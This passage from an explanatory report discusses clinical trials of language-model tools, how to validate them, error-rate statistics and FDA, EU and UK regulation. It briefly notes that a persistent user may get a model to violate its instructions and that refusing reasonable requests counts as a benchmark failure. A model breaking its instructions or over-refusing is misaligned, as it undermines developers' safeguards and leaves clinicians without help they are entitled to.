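The notes improved again. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But there was no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, or in how many people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

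Under-use may partly explain why notes improved but outcomes did not change. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Penda had added incentives to follow the advice in its earlier rollout, but the researchers added none, so the trial's results are closer to what a clinic would get if it just switched the tool on.

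None of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions appeared to result from the tool. That is reassuring about common harms, but Agweyu and colleagues note that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

### Physicians who examined the same patients

Reviewers who see only the notes can't tell whether the officer missed a symptom. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, solved this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. They could then revise the plan after receiving comments from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

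The health workers said the advice had improved care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, but the revisions lowered that figure by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose by about a quarter.

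Three academic physicians also reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients, with two reviewers for each. They judged that the advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients put the reduction at 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academic reviewers may have understood its long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Either way, the gains reviewers saw in the Kenyan notes may overstate the improvement in care.

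Laboratory tests provided an independent check on the model's advice. The advice led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each came back positive. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had recommended confirming the result before treatment, but the health worker dropped the test and kept the malaria medicine.

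The health workers were poor at telling good advice from bad. About 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The reported counts imply that health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it away. The dermatology physicians were much more selective, which suggests that a human check is less useful when the person checking has less training. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and a plan that differs from one physician's is not always worse.

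### A chatbot that interviews patients before a visit

Google's AMIE, a conversational system, questions a patient by text, suggests possible diagnoses and writes a summary for the doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 adults at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment.

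A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk or asked to end it, but no physician had to. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, which are among the cases where a chatbot could do the most harm. After each conversation, the supervising physician corrected any errors with the patient, so the results don't show what would happen without supervision.

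The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Independent raters found AMIE's lists and plans similar in overall quality to those of the patients' own clinicians, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the visit, so the comparison was not fully independent. AMIE's suggestions could have influenced both the clinicians' plans and the final diagnosis in the patient's record.

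Patients were satisfied, and clinicians said the summaries helped them prepare. But every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether AMIE led to better diagnoses or shorter visits than an ordinary appointment. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* has since announced a randomised study that could show this.

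## How can a model be validated for clinical use?

A trial shows how one product worked for one purpose with a particular group of users, but the language model inside that product can do much more. If a hospital installs a model to summarise records, a doctor can also ask it what is wrong with the patient, and it will usually answer. Even thousands of accurate summaries are no evidence that this answer is right, because diagnosis requires inferring something beyond the facts that a summary repeats from the record.

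### Abilities that nobody tested

The developer of a general language model can't list everything the model might do, so the model can't be tested as thoroughly as a blood pressure monitor, which has only one function. A new version may have abilities that nobody forecast. A single answer can also combine tasks. For example, a summary might list the breathlessness, swollen ankles and water tablet in a patient's record, then add that the patient probably has heart failure. That addition is a diagnosis, which tests of summaries don't cover.

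Regulators approach validation mainly through a product's intended use, which is the purpose, users and setting for which the developer tests it and seeks permission to sell it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent proposals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if another company built the model inside it. Stating the intended use makes testing feasible because it limits what the manufacturer has to prove, but users can still type requests that fall outside it.

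A developer can restrict the product's functions, for example by replacing the free-text box with a single button for summaries or leaving the most important decision to ordinary code. But these restrictions can fail. A long conversation can drift from general information to advice, and a persistent user may get the model to violate its instructions. Even when fixed code calculates a dose with a correct formula, the input will be wrong if the language model records a blood sugar of 180 as 108.

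Monitoring covers some of the remaining risk. Clinicians who read a sample of real conversations can learn what people ask and add tests for it. But they discover a problem only after someone has received a faulty answer, and a small sample can miss rare problems for a long time.

### From old records to routine use

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026, describes possible stages of testing. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, explains them in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Benchmarks would first test, for example, whether a product recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose, expresses uncertainty and gives the same answer to reworded questions. Refusing reasonable requests would also count as a failure. Clinical testing would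 follow, with more of it for riskier products.

A hospital that wants a model to summarise records could first test it on the records of discharged patients. Clinicians compare each summary with its record and note serious errors, such as a missing allergy. They must cut each record off at the point where a doctor would have used the model, or a later note may reveal the answer. This stage puts no patient at risk, and it can show that a product doesn't suit local patients. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites a widely deployed sepsis prediction model (not a language model) that performed poorly outside its original setting and tired staff with alerts. The hospital should stop if serious errors exceed a limit it set in advance, or if results are much worse for one group of patients.

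The next stage is silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The model works on live records, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. Live records are messier than finished ones because test results arrive late and notes may contradict each other. Too many alerts, slow answers or a higher error rate than on old records would be reasons to stop. The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output reveals a danger that staff have missed, as may have happened with one patient in the Nairobi comparison group.

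In supervised use, clinicians see the output and must approve it before it affects care. This is the first stage that tests whether they notice errors. A hospital can measure this by adding known mistakes to practice cases and counting how many the staff catch. The hospital should not move to the next stage if clinicians approve dangerous summaries, or if checking a summary takes longer than writing one. The FDA also suggests having trained actors play patients, which would let the hospital test emergencies without endangering anyone.

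A controlled trial then compares patients or clinicians with and without the tool. The hospital should drop the tool if patients do worse or if the benefit is too small to justify the cost. Few AI products of any kind have been tested this way. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis in which only 22 of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices had evidence from a randomised trial. The FDA's paper would not require a prospective study for every product. That is reasonable for a tool that formats letters, but much less so for one that decides who needs an ambulance.

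After release, the hospital or developer should keep testing the product on fixed cases, have independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for changes in the patient population. The hospital also needs agreed limits at which staff switch the tool off, and a way to work without it. There is no settled view on who should do all this. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is a good argument for the model itself, but only the hospital can see how its staff use the tool.

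### How many cases are enough?

If a model makes a serious error with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none are seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher error rate would probably have produced at least one error. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

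| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a hospital therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 4,700 cases in total. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing the test by making at least one serious error in 3,000 cases.

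The calculation also depends on conditions that are hard to meet:

- The cases must be independent. Ten summaries of the same patient's record are worth far fewer than ten summaries of different patients' records. Because NOHARM's 1,100 case versions overlap so much, a clean result on all of them would leave a bound of 1.6% to 2.6% instead of 0.3%.
- The cases must be representative. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients are pregnant, the bound for pregnant patients is about 5%.
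- The reviewers must recognise the errors. If they miss half of the serious ones, the hospital needs about 6,000 cases for the same bound.

These numbers also matter because the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, supports the idea because a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues and can catch failures nobody predicted. Its clients would save money under such a policy, but the argument has merit for mistakes that are common and easy to correct.

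Monitoring after release is much weaker for rare, serious errors. Suppose a tool makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses and clinicians review 1% of its answers. They need to review about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. By then people will have used the tool about 300,000 times, and it will have made about 300 serious errors. Incident reports would reveal some of them sooner, but omissions are easy to overlook. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed a similar trade, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

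### Why an update can void the result

The bound of 3/n applies only to the version that produced the n answers. An update may change any of the model's parameters, so it can correct some mistakes and introduce others. Even if the average score rises, the new version may fail in emergencies that the old one handled correctly. The old result still gives some reason to expect the new version to do well, but it no longer supports the claim that serious errors occur less than once in 1,000 cases. Changes to the written instructions, the documents the model searches or the software around it can have the same effect.

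Many medical products rely on a model that another company hosts and can replace without the manufacturer's knowledge. The FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A manufacturer could insist on a fixed version and advance notice of its withdrawal. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a set of test cases every night. This could catch a large change quickly, but not a small one. If the rate of serious errors rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, a run of 300 independent cases would still contain no serious errors 22% of the time.

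In the United States, a manufacturer can change a product without a new application if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has approved. The plan lists future changes and the tests each must pass. This works well for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance, such as adding Spanish instructions. A new general model is harder to fit into such a plan because nobody can list everything that will be different.

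A sensible retest would reuse all the old cases and add new ones, so that developers can't gradually tune the product to a familiar test. If the update could affect serious decisions, the hospital should also repeat the silent run, and it needs another 3,000 error-free cases to claim the same upper bound on the error rate. Keeping a model both current and validated is therefore expensive when developers release a new one every few months.

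### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, some software for clinicians does not legally count as a medical device, so its developer can sell it without the FDA's permission. Congress created this exemption in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images or signals can't qualify. Exempt software must support health professionals, not patients. According to Covington (2026), professionals must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

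The FDA's current guidance on the exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. The condition about independent review is sensible in principle, but it may not protect patients well, because apparent support from a source also made wrong answers more persuasive in the dermatology experiment.

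The FDA has no special rules yet for generative AI that counts as a device. It states that its August paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Comments on the paper closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed only years later, so final rules for generative AI may also be some way off. Until then, the ordinary device rules apply. Hekler and Buettner report that about 97% of AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

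The August paper proposes grading risk by how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In Innolitics's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though both are advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each grade would require, or which functions it considers medical devices.

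In the European Union, two laws apply to clinical AI. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before it can carry the CE mark required for sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which according to Hekler and Buettner include most healthcare AI, such as triage and diagnostic support. Developers' documentation must include known risks and performance for specific groups of patients. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as August 2, 2028, so the date in force may have changed.

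The UK has no separate AI law for medical products. Its regulator, the MHRA, applies the general rules for medical devices to software with a medical purpose, so a product's intended use determines whether it needs approval. The MHRA has also tested AI products with their developers in a programme called AI Airlock, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules.

### Which products have authorisation?

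UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the clearest US candidate for an authorised language-model product. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. A clinician sets the insulin plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take under that plan.

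UpDoc's maker calls it the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform of its kind and says it uses patient-facing language models. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that, according to a government spokesperson, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that a language model probably handles the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose. If so, the company's and the spokesperson's statements may differ only because the FDA classifies the app by its dose calculator. Or the company's announcement may refer to a later version.

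In either case, the clearance is not evidence that a language model can choose a treatment safely. The FDA compared UpDoc with an older insulin calculator and reviewed its software tests and usability studies, but no clinical studies. The approved change plan requires the dosing rules to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. If a patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention (FDA, 2025). This is a good use of restricted functions, but the public documents give no error rate for the conversation.

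Several other products have some form of official recognition without authorisation:

| Product | Purpose | US status |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Insulin instructions under a clinician's plan | Cleared, though the FDA record names no language model |
| Limbic's Unpacked | Talking therapy with an AI voice agent | In the TEMPO pilot |
| Dexcom's metabolic programme | Insights based on a glucose sensor | In the TEMPO pilot |
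| Tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary | Drafting reports on chest X-rays | Breakthrough designation |
| Modella AI's tool | Analysing pathology images and clinical data | Breakthrough designation |

Breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA during development, but not permission to sell. In the TEMPO pilot, the agency may choose not to enforce its authorisation requirement while a company collects data from real patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each of Limbic's patients. Ordinary consumer chatbots, which far more people use for health questions, currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, according to MedTech Dive.

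### Graded autonomy or review every time?

The FDA's two scales allow graded autonomy, in which software may act with less supervision when a mistake would do little harm. One of the paper's examples is software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat. The FDA places this below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself, because that treatment can cause fatal bleeding.

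Others want a clinician to check every output. Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, sort tasks by possible harm and by how easily staff could reverse a mistake. They rate drafting a discharge summary as low risk and preparing a case summary for a ward round as moderate risk, but require a clinician to review both. They would allow models to be used for dosing, triage and ventilator settings only in research or closely governed pilots. Their caution is understandable in intensive care, where a wrong setting can kill within minutes. However, the framework rests on six specialists' judgement rather than a trial, and their literature search ended in January 2025.

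Requiring review makes sense because a general model can fail in ways that nobody thought to test, and a clinician may know something about the patient that is missing from the record. Patients also seem to want it. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey of 11,004 US adults in which 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment.

But review works only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad, and the health workers in Nigeria mostly could not. Review also takes time. If 200 patients each need two insulin adjustments a week and a nurse spends three minutes checking each one, the checks take 20 hours a week. A clinic without a spare nurse would have to leave some patients on the wrong dose.

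The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents the companies that sell these tools, but delay can do real harm, particularly where there are few clinicians. Suppose a tool makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch half of these errors. Review then protects one patient in every 2,000 decisions. If waiting for review seriously harms more than one patient in 2,000, requiring it does more harm than good. The wait may be harmless when the patient is stable and the decision is reversible, but it may cause harm when the alternative to using the tool is no care at all.

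UpDoc's design is a workable compromise for repetitive decisions. The clinician reviews the rules once instead of checking every dose, the software acts only within those rules, and patients with unexpected symptoms are sent to a human. It would be much harder to use this design for diagnosing a new illness, because a clinician can't write treatment rules before anyone knows what is wrong.
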